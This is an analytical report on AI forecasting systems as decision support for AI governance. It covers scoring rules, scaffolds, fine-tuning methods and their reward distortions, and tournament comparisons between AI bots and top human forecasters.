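# Forecasting and analysis tools as decision support for AI governance

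## What do governments need to know about AI, and which tools might tell them?

Decision support means the people, methods and software that help someone choose between options. In AI governance, the making and enforcing of rules for AI, that someone is usually a minister, legislator or agency head. The help has mostly come from civil servants, expert committees, intelligence agencies and consultations with industry. Their advice can take months or years to produce, and AI changes faster than that. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, pointed out in his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in only four years, models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies.

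On this view, governments lack situational awareness. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), uses the term for the ability to monitor emerging AI capabilities and risks and to understand what they mean for national security and society. More fully, situational awareness is a government's working knowledge of what is happening, what is likely to happen next, and what its options would lead to. Governments could get it from bounded tools, each of which does one kind of task with limited inputs, outputs and powers to act. They could also get it from a general AI adviser, a broadly capable model that a decision-maker can consult on any question, including what to do.

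### One decision and what it depends on

One question is whether the United States should require a licence for the next generation of frontier models, meaning the most capable general AI models at a given date. In November 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation that would include risk assessments, testing and limits on how fast AI may improve itself. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that agencies or government-licensed outside organisations would do the testing, and that the government could block both commercial releases and internal training. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a draft from Senate negotiators would also let the government block unsafe models. Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027, but one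 academic interviewed by Stanton expects the president to veto anything they pass.

The US may already have something like a licensing system for AI models. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 disclaimed any mandatory licensing of new models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department put export controls on two Anthropic models, which took them out of public use. OpenAI then limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request until officials cleared it in July. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, described these events in an article titled *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. That label is debatable because no statute backs the arrangement, but officials were clearly making release decisions one model at a time.

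An adviser deciding whether to recommend a statutory licence would start with what today's models can do, because the case for a licence depends on how dangerous they are. AI companies hold most of the evidence. *Beyond Corporate Promises*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that policymakers need to know how companies intend their models to behave, how closely the models match that intention, and what they are capable of. There is little dispute about this need, and OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* also calls for institutions that evaluate frontier AI and give policymakers reliable information. But the information companies volunteer is patchy. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes their reporting on how much of their own research AI now does as incomplete and uneven.

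Test scores are of limited help to governments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of a model that scores 90% on a programming benchmark, a standard set of test problems, but may still be unable to build working software. A licensing rule needs a level of risk, and Barnett (2026) finds in *The Closing Window* that it is hard to derive one from benchmark results. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours a halt to frontier development, but the two sources agree about the limits of benchmarks.

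The licence also has to fit models that do not exist yet. Suppose Congress requires one for models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year. Over two years, that is a factor of 9 to 3,600, so a threshold that works in 2027 might need a modest correction by 2029 or might be worthless. The International AI Safety Report, using the upper bound of current estimates, arrives at 10 to 100 times less computing power by 2030. Barnett's lowest rate would give a factor of 81 over four years. The two estimates may not measure quite the same thing, which also makes the threshold harder to draft.

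Warning of a sudden jump would be very useful here, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) finds that no real-time indicators yet provide it. It suggests some candidates, such as the share of a company's code that AI writes and the number and length of the experiments that AI agents run, and notes that the companies are best placed to measure them. The adviser would also want to know what effects each option would have, such as whether a licence would slow developers or just push their training runs abroad.

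Barnett says a state that slows only its own companies risks falling behind its rivals, and Amodei pairs his proposals with tighter controls on chip exports to China. So the adviser also needs to know how far behind Chinese developers are and how many advanced chips they have. Smuggling makes the chip count unreliable, because smuggled chips may leave no trace in financial or supply-chain records.

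Some existing rules are promises, and the adviser needs to know whether the parties are keeping them. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord in September 2026 on internal controls, audits and board oversight. If the companies honour it, the case for a statute weakens. Promises between states are harder to check. The Institute for Progress's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* recommends using the existing dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. Some promises may be impossible to check because, as Barnett points out, nobody can yet prove to a rival that every copy of a trained model is gone.

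Finally, the evidence has to be genuine. A leaked test report, a satellite photograph of an undeclared data centre or a recording of an executive admitting to a hidden incident could change the decision, and someone with a motive could fake any of them.

### Four bounded tools and one rival

Each kind of bounded tool covers part of what the adviser needs:

- Forecasting systems give probabilities for future events. They could estimate when a Chinese developer will match today's best American model, or how many companies would apply for a licence in its first year.
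- Tools for intelligence analysis sift reports, company filings, trade data and images to work out what rivals and developers are doing now. Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026), from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, imagines one that takes any news story and returns the likely incentives behind it.
- Data processing for treaty verification compares what a party has declared with other records, such as satellite imagery, power infrastructure and the paper trail of chip sales, and flags mismatches for inspectors.
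- Tools that establish where media came from deal in provenance, a record of a file's origin and of any changes to it. They bear on whether the leaked report or the recording is authentic.

None of these tools measures what a model can do. That requires direct testing by bodies such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with access that companies grant or the law compels. The tools can organise evidence about capabilities and extrapolate from it, but they have little to work with if companies keep that evidence to themselves.

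Others propose putting the whole question to a general AI adviser instead, because they think an issue like licensing is too open-ended to divide into parts that bounded tools can handle.

A different objection is that governments should rely less on prediction. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) argues that AI is hard to predict because experts' estimates of when major advances will arrive differ by orders of magnitude, and new abilities can appear abruptly. Under capability-based planning, a government works out which powers, staff and resources it would need across many possible futures, and decides in advance who will act. Dutch flood planners and US defence planners already work in a similar way. Barnett makes a related argument that governments should act early to keep their options open, because nobody can foresee a point of no return. The objection is a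 good reason not to base a licensing regime on one expected date, but it applies much less to the other tools, because a government that plans to monitor and adapt still has to find out what rivals are doing and whether agreements hold.

### Forecasts and how to score them

Much of the evidence about these tools depends on the vocabulary of forecasting. A forecasting question is a question about the future with a deadline and written rules for deciding the answer. "Will China catch up?" is a reasonable thing for an official to ask, but it has neither, so nobody could score the answer. A version that could be scored is "Will a Chinese company, before 1 July 2027, release a model that scores at least as high on a named cybersecurity test as the best American model did on 1 January 2027?" The rules would have to settle whose test results count, whether a paid online service is a "release" or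 only a model that anyone can download, and what happens if the test's owner withdraws it. Resolution means deciding, under those rules, how the question came out. The forecasting tool Forethought imagines would write the precise questions itself. If a user asked how good British AI will be in two years, it would produce several versions, forecast each, and explain where the answers might differ from what the user had in mind.

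Forecast probabilities come from several sources. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract that pays $1 trades at 62 cents, the price can be read as a probability of about 62%. This is approximate, because traders pay less for contracts that lock up their money for years. In a prediction poll, a platform collects probabilities directly from many people, scores them and combines them, often giving more weight to people with better records. Superforecasters are people with a proven record of unusually accurate forecasts. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers popularised the word through a tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015, where it meant roughly the top 2% of their volunteers. Metaculus, which runs prediction polls, calls its selected experts "Pros". AI systems now produce forecasts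 too, and in February 2026 Forethought rated them comparable to strong human performers.

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the average, over all the questions, of the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. A forecast of 50% always scores 0.25, so a forecaster whose average is above 0.25 would have done better by answering 50% to every question.

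Squaring the difference makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters do best, on average, by reporting their true beliefs. If a forecaster believes the chance is *q* and reports *p*, their expected score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), where lower is better. Only the first term depends on the report, and it is zero when *p* equals *q*. Someone who believes 80% has an expected score of 0.16 if they report 80%, and 0.20 if they report 100%, perhaps to look decisive. Without squaring, the expected scores would be 0.32 for the honest report and 0.20 for the exaggerated one, so the rule would reward exaggeration.

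A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply, so about 80% of the events given an 80% chance come true. Calibration is only part of accuracy. Suppose 50 of 100 questions turn out "yes". A forecaster who answers 50% to all of them is perfectly calibrated and gets a Brier score of 0.25 (lower is better), but gives the government no information about which events are more likely. A forecaster who answers 80% to half of the questions and 20% to the other half is just as well calibrated if 40 events in the first half and 10 in the second happen, and scores 0.16.

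Brier scores also need careful interpretation for rare events, which matter a great deal in AI policy. Suppose a serious accident occurs on one question in a hundred. A forecaster who always says 0% scores 0.0100 and one who always says 1% scores 0.0099. The scores are nearly identical, though the first forecaster has told the government that the accident cannot happen. Scores on different sets of questions are also hard to compare, because everyone tends to score better on an easy set.

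### Accuracy, use and relevance

A tool can be tested on three things: whether it is accurate, whether officials use it, and whether it answers their question. A good result on one is weak evidence of a good result on the others.

A forecasting system's accuracy can be measured with a Brier score. For a tool that checks treaties or recordings, the measures are the share of violations or fakes it catches and how often it raises a false alarm. A government has to be able to examine a tool to measure its accuracy in either case. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (2026) argues that governments have limited ability to scrutinise the AI systems they deploy in foreign policy, because outside access to those systems is inadequate. The same difficulty applies to a general adviser.

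Whether governments use these tools depends more on people and offices than on how well the tools score. Forethought expects governments and other large organisations to be the main early users, but only where some person or group inside has reason to stake their reputation on adopting a tool. A reader with experience in strategic foresight, commenting on Forethought's *AI tools for strategic awareness*, doubted that people often read the output of scenario exercises, and thought the main value often came from getting the relevant people into a room to think about the future. If this one practitioner's impression is right, a tool that automates the exercise could produce a better document but leave officials less prepared.

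Relevance is the easiest of the three to overlook, because a question has to be precise before anyone can score forecasts of it, and making it precise can turn it into a different question. The licensing adviser wants to know whether the next generation of models will be dangerous enough to justify the cost of a licence. Even if a forecasting system predicted next year's benchmark scores almost perfectly and officials read its forecasts every week, the adviser would still have to judge how much danger a given score represents.

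## How do AI forecasting systems work, and does specialized training beat a general model?

An official who wants to know how likely a licensing law is to pass could ask a chatbot. Developers of forecasting systems start with the same kind of AI, a large language model, and try to make its probabilities more accurate. Some leave the model unchanged and build a scaffold, which is software that directs the model's searches, repeated runs and final calculation. Others retrain the model on past questions and reward it for accurate probabilities. A few combine a scaffold with retraining.

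### One question from start to finish

In January 2025 President Trump ordered that the Gulf of Mexico be renamed the Gulf of America. A Metaculus tournament that spring asked whether the reference site WorldAtlas.com would display the new name before 1 July. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes how a scaffold around Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro handled the question.

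The system first has to work out what the answer depends on, which here includes whether other map publishers had switched and how WorldAtlas makes its maps. Mantic, a forecasting company, gives another example in Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*. To forecast whether the United States would attack Venezuela before 2026, its research agents look for news of a military buildup in the Caribbean, statements by Trump and the state of the Venezuelan economy. Murphy's system takes up to ten steps and keeps a running note with a probability, the evidence for and against, and the open questions. The open questions guide the next search.

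The search can be elaborate. GreeneiBot2 won Metaculus's Spring 2026 tournament for AI forecasters. According to its maker's description, which Metaculus published, it runs several research processes in parallel: a news service, two Perplexity search models, a GPT-5 search, and assistants that take screenshots of the web pages that will be used to resolve the question. Less is public about Cassi, a commercial system that came sixth in that tournament. Murphy reports that it uses search and other tools and that, when a question comes from a prediction market, its prompt includes the crowd's current estimate. Its score on those questions therefore partly reflects the crowd's accuracy.

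Filtering by date matters mainly when developers test a system. Most tests are backtests, which use questions that have already resolved and hide later information from the system. If later information gets through, which is called leakage, the system can look up the answer. Murphy uses four defences. Its search engine returns only pages from before the forecast date, a second model removes results that mention later events, its data tools return no figures from after that date, and the system cannot open the sites that decide the question. An audit still flagged later information in 1.5% of the results that got through. If the leaks were spread evenly, a system that reads 30 results per question would see at least one on about a third of its questions, though many of them would not reveal the answer.

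Strict filters can also leave a model relying on outdated information. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) includes a run on whether Trump would hold a diplomatic meeting with Iran by 30 June 2026, with a forecast date of 11 June. The filter rejected the pages the model tried to open, so the model fell back on Trump's first term and searched for his 2024 campaign positions. It gave a probability of 20%. No meeting took place, so the forecast earned an excellent Brier score of 0.04, even though the model's information was about two years old.

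That run may not be unusual. In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) checked 150 runs on 30 live questions from the prediction market Polymarket. Runs with reasoning errors picked the right outcome about as often as runs without them.

Because one run can go wrong in many ways, most systems run the model several times. Averaging the runs guards against a bad one but can also dilute a good one, as happened when Murphy ran the model five times on the WorldAtlas question. In one run, the probability fell to 5% after the first search because attempts to rename places usually fail. It jumped to 65% when the model found Trump's order and a report that Google Maps had changed its label, and it stayed there through seven inconclusive steps. The model then lowered its final answer to 28%, reasoning that WorldAtlas uses fixed map images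 that someone has to edit by hand and that sites like that are slow to update. The other four runs missed this and averaged about 64%, so the overall average was 57%. WorldAtlas did not make the change in time, which gave the average a Brier score of 0.32, compared with 0.08 for the 28% run alone.

Mantic's system has the model describe several scenarios in which the event might happen, each with a weight and a spread of possible dates, rather than state a probability directly. The software then combines the scenarios into a weighted average. For example, if the question is whether a licensing statute will pass by the end of 2027, the model might give a 20% weight to a serious accident that makes a law 70% likely by then, and an 80% weight to continued deadlock, in which a law is 5% likely. The forecast is 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 18%. An official can see, and disagree with, the assumption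 that most affects the forecast.

The software then combines the runs, usually with a mean or a median. Some systems average log-odds instead, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), which gives more weight to confident runs. The plain average of 50% and 98% is 74%, but averaging their log-odds gives about 87%. In Murphy's tests, averaging log-odds did slightly better than the plain average.

The last step is recalibration, which corrects a habit of being too confident or too cautious. The usual method is Platt scaling:

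*p*′ = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* · ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) + *b*))

Here *p* is the system's probability and *p*′ is the corrected one. The developer chooses the *a* and *b* that best fit questions that have already resolved. The correction moves forecasts away from 50% if *a* is above 1 and towards 50% if it is below 1, while *b* shifts all forecasts up or down. With *a* = 1.5 and *b* = 0, a forecast of 80% becomes 89%.

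Recalibration may be becoming less useful. Murphy saw small gains with an older model, Kimi K2.5, but no clear gain with Gemini 3.1 Pro. One developer in *Strategy Advice from AI Forecasting Bot Makers Spring 2026* tried related corrections and dropped them because they made calibration worse.

### What the scaffold adds

Metaculus's tournaments give the best evidence on scaffolds because Metaculus enters its own plain bots alongside other participants' bots. Each plain bot does one round of news search, puts the results into a prompt of about 30 lines, runs the model five times and combines the answers. The plain bots differ only in which model they use.

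The scores are in peer points, which compare the probability a bot gave to the actual outcome with the probabilities its competitors gave. A score of ten means the bot's probability was roughly a tenth higher, such as 66% where the others typically gave 60%.

Until late 2025, scaffolds did not seem to matter much. A plain bot running OpenAI's o3 came second of 96 in the second quarter of 2025, and Metaculus concluded that the underlying model was the most important factor. After surveying 39 bot makers that autumn, Metaculus concluded that the choice of scaffold makes a much larger difference once everybody uses a frontier model. The top five scaffolded bots of Fall 2025 beat their plain baseline by 5 to 11 points a question. Metaculus equates this to about nine months of progress in the models, at 0.9 points a month. At that rate, 5 points would be under six months of progress and 11 would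 be about a year.

In Spring 2026, none of Metaculus's own bots reached the top ten, for the first time. The best, running GPT-5.1, came 18th of 173. The best single-prompt bot had already slipped to 14th the previous autumn, when a version with more active search came tenth. Leading outside developers still relied on strong general models alongside their scaffolds. Of the ten highest-placed who answered the spring survey, all used GPT-5.2 or later for their final forecasts, and nine used GPT-5.4. Metaculus kept its own bots unchanged all season, while competitors could switch to newer models. Newer models, rather than better scaffolding, may therefore explain part of the gap.

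The spring survey does not show which parts of a scaffold help. Metaculus compared 33 features of the bots with their scores and found no statistically significant correlation after correcting for the number of tests. Using GPT-5.4 had the strongest correlation with score, at 0.42. Reading web pages directly, checking similar questions or markets, and researching sub-questions had weaker positive correlations. Combining several forecasts had a slightly negative one, which is odd because Metaculus found that a team of the best two to ten bots did better than the best bot alone. The survey is probably too small and too confounded to reveal much about the effect of any single feature. For example, developers who spent more hours on their bots scored somewhat better, but they may differ from the others in many other ways.

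In a controlled comparison, Metaculus ran eight models in both a standard version and a version that reasons for longer, and the longer-reasoning version scored higher every time. GPT-5.1's average score rose from 4.6 to 11.3 points, about as much as a good scaffold adds. Changing the search provider made no clear difference in tests of eleven setups built around the same model.

Murphy tested the running note by removing it. Scores are on the Brier Index, a rescaled Brier score where 100 is perfect and always answering 50% scores 50. The note added 3.0 points with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2.0 with the smaller Gemini 3 Flash, but with GPT-5.4 the score fell by an insignificant 0.4. Murphy does not know why. Some scaffolding probably makes up for weaknesses of a particular model, so a government that bought a scaffold would have to retest it whenever the underlying model changed.

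### Training on how events turned out

Retraining changes the model itself. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever earned a high reward. Forecasting suits it well, because time supplies the correct answers for free. The loop works like this:

1. The developer picks a question that resolved after the model's original training data ends, so the model cannot remember the answer.
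2. The model receives the question and information from before a chosen forecast date.
3. It forecasts several times, often four or eight. The runs differ because the model chooses its words partly at random.
4. Each run earns a reward from a proper scoring rule, such as 1 minus the run's Brier score.
5. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each run's reward. It then adjusts the model so that runs like the above-average ones become more likely.

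Suppose the event happened and four runs of the model gave forecasts of 40%, 60%, 70% and 90%. Their rewards are 0.64, 0.84, 0.91 and 0.99, which average 0.845. The 90% run is 0.145 above average and the 40% run is 0.205 below, so training moves the model towards higher forecasts on questions like this. That shift may be wrong if the event really had only a 30% chance of happening. Over thousands of questions, luck should even out, so that accurate probabilities get the highest average reward.

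The published projects all start from open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain, but they train them on different parts of forecasting. Mantic tuned OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 yes-or-no questions. Its research agents gathered the evidence beforehand, so the model was trained only to turn evidence into a probability. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) used much the same approach to train Qwen3-32B, a Chinese model, on 5,120 questions that software wrote from news articles. Its reward was the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, which penalizes confident mistakes very heavily. Mantic also tried a logarithmic reward but found that training was more stable with the Brier score.

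In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, OpenForecaster, to answer questions that have no fixed list of options, such as who would become Ukraine's next prime minister. They generated about 52,000 of these questions from 248,000 news articles, and the model gives each answer with a probability that it is right. With a Brier-type reward alone, the model answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time, because a correct guess given with low confidence earned almost no reward. Adding a full point for a correct answer cut this to about 4%. The extra point does not depend on the stated probability, so the model still does best by stating that probability honestly.

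Afifi and colleagues include search in the training loop, as do Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *ALPHABET*, so training also shapes which evidence the model looks for. Ye's team also asked the model about each event on several dates before the event resolved. On questions from the same source, multi-date training lowered the Brier score to 0.626, from 0.668 with single-date training, and it helped most for forecasts made more than two weeks ahead.

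Chai and colleagues based the reward on another model's grades instead of on outcomes. The grader scored each stretch of research on its searches, use of evidence, reasoning, probabilities and record-keeping, and penalized invented facts. This avoids waiting for events to resolve and avoids rewarding lucky guesses, but it depends on the grader's ability to recognize good forecasting.

### How standardizing rewards distorts probabilities

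Most of these projects use a popular training method called GRPO, which normally has one more step. After subtracting the group's average reward, it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which measures how far apart they are. This is fairly harmless in mathematics or coding, but Ye and colleagues show that in forecasting it can teach a model to exaggerate.

Dividing rewards by their spread removes differences in size that matter in forecasting. Suppose the evidence supports 80% and the runs cluster around that figure. If the event happens, moving a forecast by one percentage point changes its reward by about 0.004. If the event does not happen, the same move changes the reward by about 0.016, so the rewards are four times as spread out. Dividing by the spread therefore gives a surprise "no" a quarter of the weight it should have relative to a "yes", which weakens the large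 penalties that keep a forecaster from overclaiming.

Ye and colleagues give a formula for the probability that training then aims at. With two outcomes, and leaving out a small constant, it is:

*q̃* = (*q*/σ_yes) / (*q*/σ_yes + (1 − *q*)/σ_no)

Here *q* is the probability the evidence supports, and σ_yes and σ_no are the standard deviations of the rewards if the event happens and if it does not. In the example, *q* is 0.8 and σ_no is four times σ_yes, so the target is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2/4), or 94%. As the runs move up to 94%, the imbalance grows and the target rises to about 98%, although the evidence still supports 80%.

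With more than two outcomes, the distortion can also flatten a forecast or shift probability between options. In their experiments, it made forecasts too extreme. They trained the same model with and without the division, under both the Brier and the log score. The models picked the right outcome about equally often, but those trained with the division gave worse probabilities, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem. Mantic, Turtel's team and Chandak's team also leave the division out.

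### Tuned models against general ones

In every project, training made the original model much better. The table gives the score after training, the score before training in brackets where the team reports it, and a general model's score on the same test. Scores in different rows are not comparable because the questions and some of the scales differ.

| Team | Model trained | Test | After training (before) | General model |
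|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines (Mantic) | gpt-oss-120b | Backtest, Metaculus questions from the second quarter of 2025 | 45.8 (38.6), higher is better | Gemini 3 Pro, marginally lower |
| Turtel and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | Backtest, 293 Metaculus questions from February 2025 on | Brier 0.179 (0.247) | Qwen3-235B, 0.211 |
| Chandak and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Backtest, 302 open-ended questions, May to August 2025 | Better than GPT-OSS-120B on a Brier-type score | GPT-OSS-120B |
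| Ye and colleagues | GLM-4.5-Air | Backtest, 230 events, March to May 2026 | Brier 0.626 (0.731), on a scale up to 2 | Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.624 |
| Afifi and colleagues | Qwen3.5-35B | Backtest, 265 Polymarket questions | Brier 0.254 | Claude Opus 4.5, 0.256 |
| Chai and colleagues | Qwen3.6-35B | Live, 229 ForecastBench questions | Brier 0.151 (0.198) | Kimi K2.6, 0.175; GPT-5.5, 0.184 |

Mantic's scores are on Metaculus's baseline scale, where always answering 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Tuning raised the score from 38.6 to 45.8, which means that the typical probability on the actual outcome went from about 65% to about 69%. The tuned model matched Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4, the leading general models in the test. This result may overstate the tuned model's forecasting skill, because the training questions run from August 2024 to December 2025 and the test questions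 come from the middle of that period. Tuning could have taught the model facts about 2025 that the general models lacked. The teams led by Turtel, Ye and Afifi avoided this problem by testing only on questions later than their training questions.

Mantic also looked for the best combination of five forecasts from different models, which turned out to be two from the tuned model (40% of the weight) and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. The tuned model helped because its errors differed from those of the others, while Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 tended to make similar predictions. Adding tuned models to such combinations could be their most practical use, even when they are no better individually. This approach is still experimental, and Mantic's tournament results up to the end of 2025 came without any fine-tuning.

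Afifi and colleagues' small model roughly tied with Claude Opus 4.5, leading by 0.002 on 265 questions, though they present the result as a small model beating the frontier. It led Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.6 Flash by more, from 0.019 to 0.032. But every system scored worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always answering 50%. The test was hard by design, since it hid the market price and left out questions that traders considered nearly settled. The small model's clearer advantage is cost, at about 1 cent a question against 24 cents for Opus.

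Claude Sonnet 4.6, the general model in Ye's main test, was about level with the tuned model there and ahead of it on a second benchmark, FutureX (0.497 to 0.528). Ye's team also gave several models the articles that the tuned model had found and asked each for a forecast without further searching. The newer GPT-5.6 Terra scored 0.612 and the tuned model 0.628. That difference is within the margin of error, which suggests that a newer general model with no special training had already caught up. Training made the model better at finding evidence, since every model given the articles scored 0.011 to 0.016 better with the tuned model's articles than with the original model's, but most of the improvement came from turning the evidence into a probability.

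Turtel's team compared its model only with others from the Qwen family. Murphy's backtest partly widens the comparison by including Foresight-32B, a tuned model from the same company, Lightning Rod Labs. On shared questions, Foresight-32B came 5.6 Brier Index points behind Murphy's scaffold around an unmodified Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Cassi came 2.4 points behind. Murphy was testing his own system, however, and the rivals' results date from late 2025. OpenForecaster trailed a few larger models on Metaculus questions. When Ye's team applied its training method to GLM-4.5-Air, the model improved on FutureX but got worse on the team's main test, from 0.731 to 0.765.

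Chai's result is the best evidence for specialization because the questions were live, so no model could benefit from leaked answers. On 126 live Polymarket questions, Chai's model had the best Brier score of any AI (lower is better), at 0.147 against 0.153 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 0.205 for GPT-5.5, though the market did better. But the comparison was uneven because the tuned model could condense its notes and clear its working memory as it went, while the general models ran in a simpler scaffold without that tool. Giving the same tool to the Qwen model without the specialized training improved its score from 0.221 to 0.193. Nobody knows how much the tool would have helped GPT-5.5, and OpenAI had already released its successor, GPT-5.6.

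The experiments also suggest that training cannot replace the scaffold. When Mantic tuned gpt-oss-120b without its research and forecasting tools, the model gained 3 points instead of 7 and never reached the untuned model's score with those tools. When Chai's team trained Qwen without the note-condensing tool, one of the two training methods produced no real gain on ForecastBench and a worse score on Polymarket.

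Specialized training does not yet beat the best general models. It can bring a much smaller and cheaper model roughly level with the leading general models from some months earlier, but companies keep releasing newer ones. No published test has compared a tuned model with the newest general models on live questions using the same good scaffold. Training a frontier model this way might produce something clearly better than both, but it would need the cooperation of the company that owns the model.

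### Are these systems narrow?

An AI forecasting system takes a question with resolution rules, reads some documents and returns a probability with its reasoning. Its actions are usually limited to searching, opening pages and sometimes running calculations, although GreeneiBot2 can also use a tool that operates a web browser.

Most AI forecasting systems are built on general-purpose models. The leading tournament bots run on the same GPT models that people use to write software and draft memos. Without the forecasting software around the model, an official would again have a general adviser. Retraining a model to forecast does not make it solely a forecasting tool either. Training OpenForecaster on news questions changed its general behaviour, improving its calibration on tests of factual knowledge and science that were not part of the training. The limits on such a system come mostly from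 the software and permissions around it, which whoever runs it can loosen.

A small tuned model with 8 billion or 35 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) is much less capable overall than a frontier model, so if it matches one at forecasting, its skill is concentrated there. A government might prefer such a model if it wanted forecasts without giving a highly capable system access to its business. It could also run the model on its own computers. Today, the forecasts would probably be somewhat less accurate than those from the newest general model with a good scaffold.

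## Are AI forecasters as accurate as the best humans and as market prices?

On questions that resolve within a few months, a team of the best AI forecasters now does about as well as a team of top human forecasters. But most AI systems do worse than prediction market prices, and none has clearly beaten them. The best evidence for both findings comes from live tests, in which the systems forecast events before anyone knows the outcome. Backtests, which use questions whose outcomes are already known, have sometimes made AI forecasters look better than they are.

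### Ten bots against ten Pros

Since 2024, Metaculus has put some of the questions from its bot tournaments to ten of its Pros. In spring 2026, the Pros answered 99 of the 297 questions in the bot tournament. Typical questions were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing before 15 March. The bots could not see the Pros' forecasts. Metaculus formed a bot team from the ten bots that did best on the questions the Pros did not answer, so no bot could earn a place through luck on the shared questions. On a yes-or-no question, each team's forecast is the median of its members' probabilities.

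The head-to-head score compares the probabilities that the two teams gave to what actually happened:

score = 100 × ln(*p*_bots / *p*_Pros)

A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better. If an event happens after the Pros gave it 70% and the bots gave it 57%, the bots score about −20. If the bots gave it 69%, they score about −1.4. Metaculus averages these scores across all shared questions. It published the latest result on 1 December 2026, and *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares it with the earlier ones.

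| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 (inferred from the p-value) |

The confidence interval gives the range of true averages that fit the results reasonably well. It includes zero for both 2026 seasons, so the difference between the teams is not statistically significant. The p-value for summer was 0.935, which means that if the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap of at least 0.26 points about 94% of the time. It does not mean there is a 94% chance that they are equally good, and Metaculus warned against reading the similar spring result as a tie.

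The result for the last quarter of 2024 shows why. Its interval also included zero, but the Pros won the next two seasons by 18 and 20 points. There were too few questions, and scores varied too much between them, to detect a gap of 9 points. The 2026 results are more informative because their intervals are narrower and exclude gaps as large as those of 2025. Pooling the two 2026 seasons gives an average of about −1, with an interval from about −4 to 2. The bots could therefore be slightly better, or the Pros could still be ahead by roughly the difference between giving 70% and 67% to events that happen.

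The bots and the Pros nearly tied on average in the spring, but the Pros did better on 64% of the questions, while the bots' wins were often by larger margins. The bots were ahead on numerical questions (3.47) and behind on yes-or-no (−2.51) and multiple-choice questions (−5.02). These samples are small, with only nine multiple-choice questions.

An official who consults one bot will probably not get forecasts as accurate as the team's. The best single bot scored −4.51 against the Pro team in spring. In Metaculus's individual rankings that season, nine of the ten Pros beat every bot. In summer, Pros held the top four places and six of the top ten. Adding more bots does not help either, since a team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08.

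### The Metaculus Cup

Humans and bots compete directly in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest of about fifty questions. Humans took the first two places in the Spring 2026 Cup and a bot from the forecasting company Preseen came third, according to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, an early July essay on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten. The essay also reports that Metaculus forecasters gave a bot a 15% chance of winning the Summer Cup.

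On 20 August, a bot called laertes led that Cup with 661 points. The humans benshindel (621) and Hippopotamus_bartholomeus (588) came next, followed by the bots cassi (557) and manticAI (533). De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, counted five bots in the top ten. The Fall Cup runs until 1 January 2027, so Metaculus has not named its winner.

Rankings in a contest this short depend heavily on luck. Partway through the summer, only two of the humans and two of the bots from the spring top ten were in the top ten again, and one of Preseen's bots had dropped to 40th. Contests can also reward gambling. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a set of questions about American politics in 2025, forecast from 2023. A forecaster who thinks either candidate is equally likely to win the presidential election could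 pick one and answer every question as if that candidate had won. This would give excellent results half the time, and it is far more likely to top a leaderboard than forecasts that reflect the forecaster's actual uncertainty.

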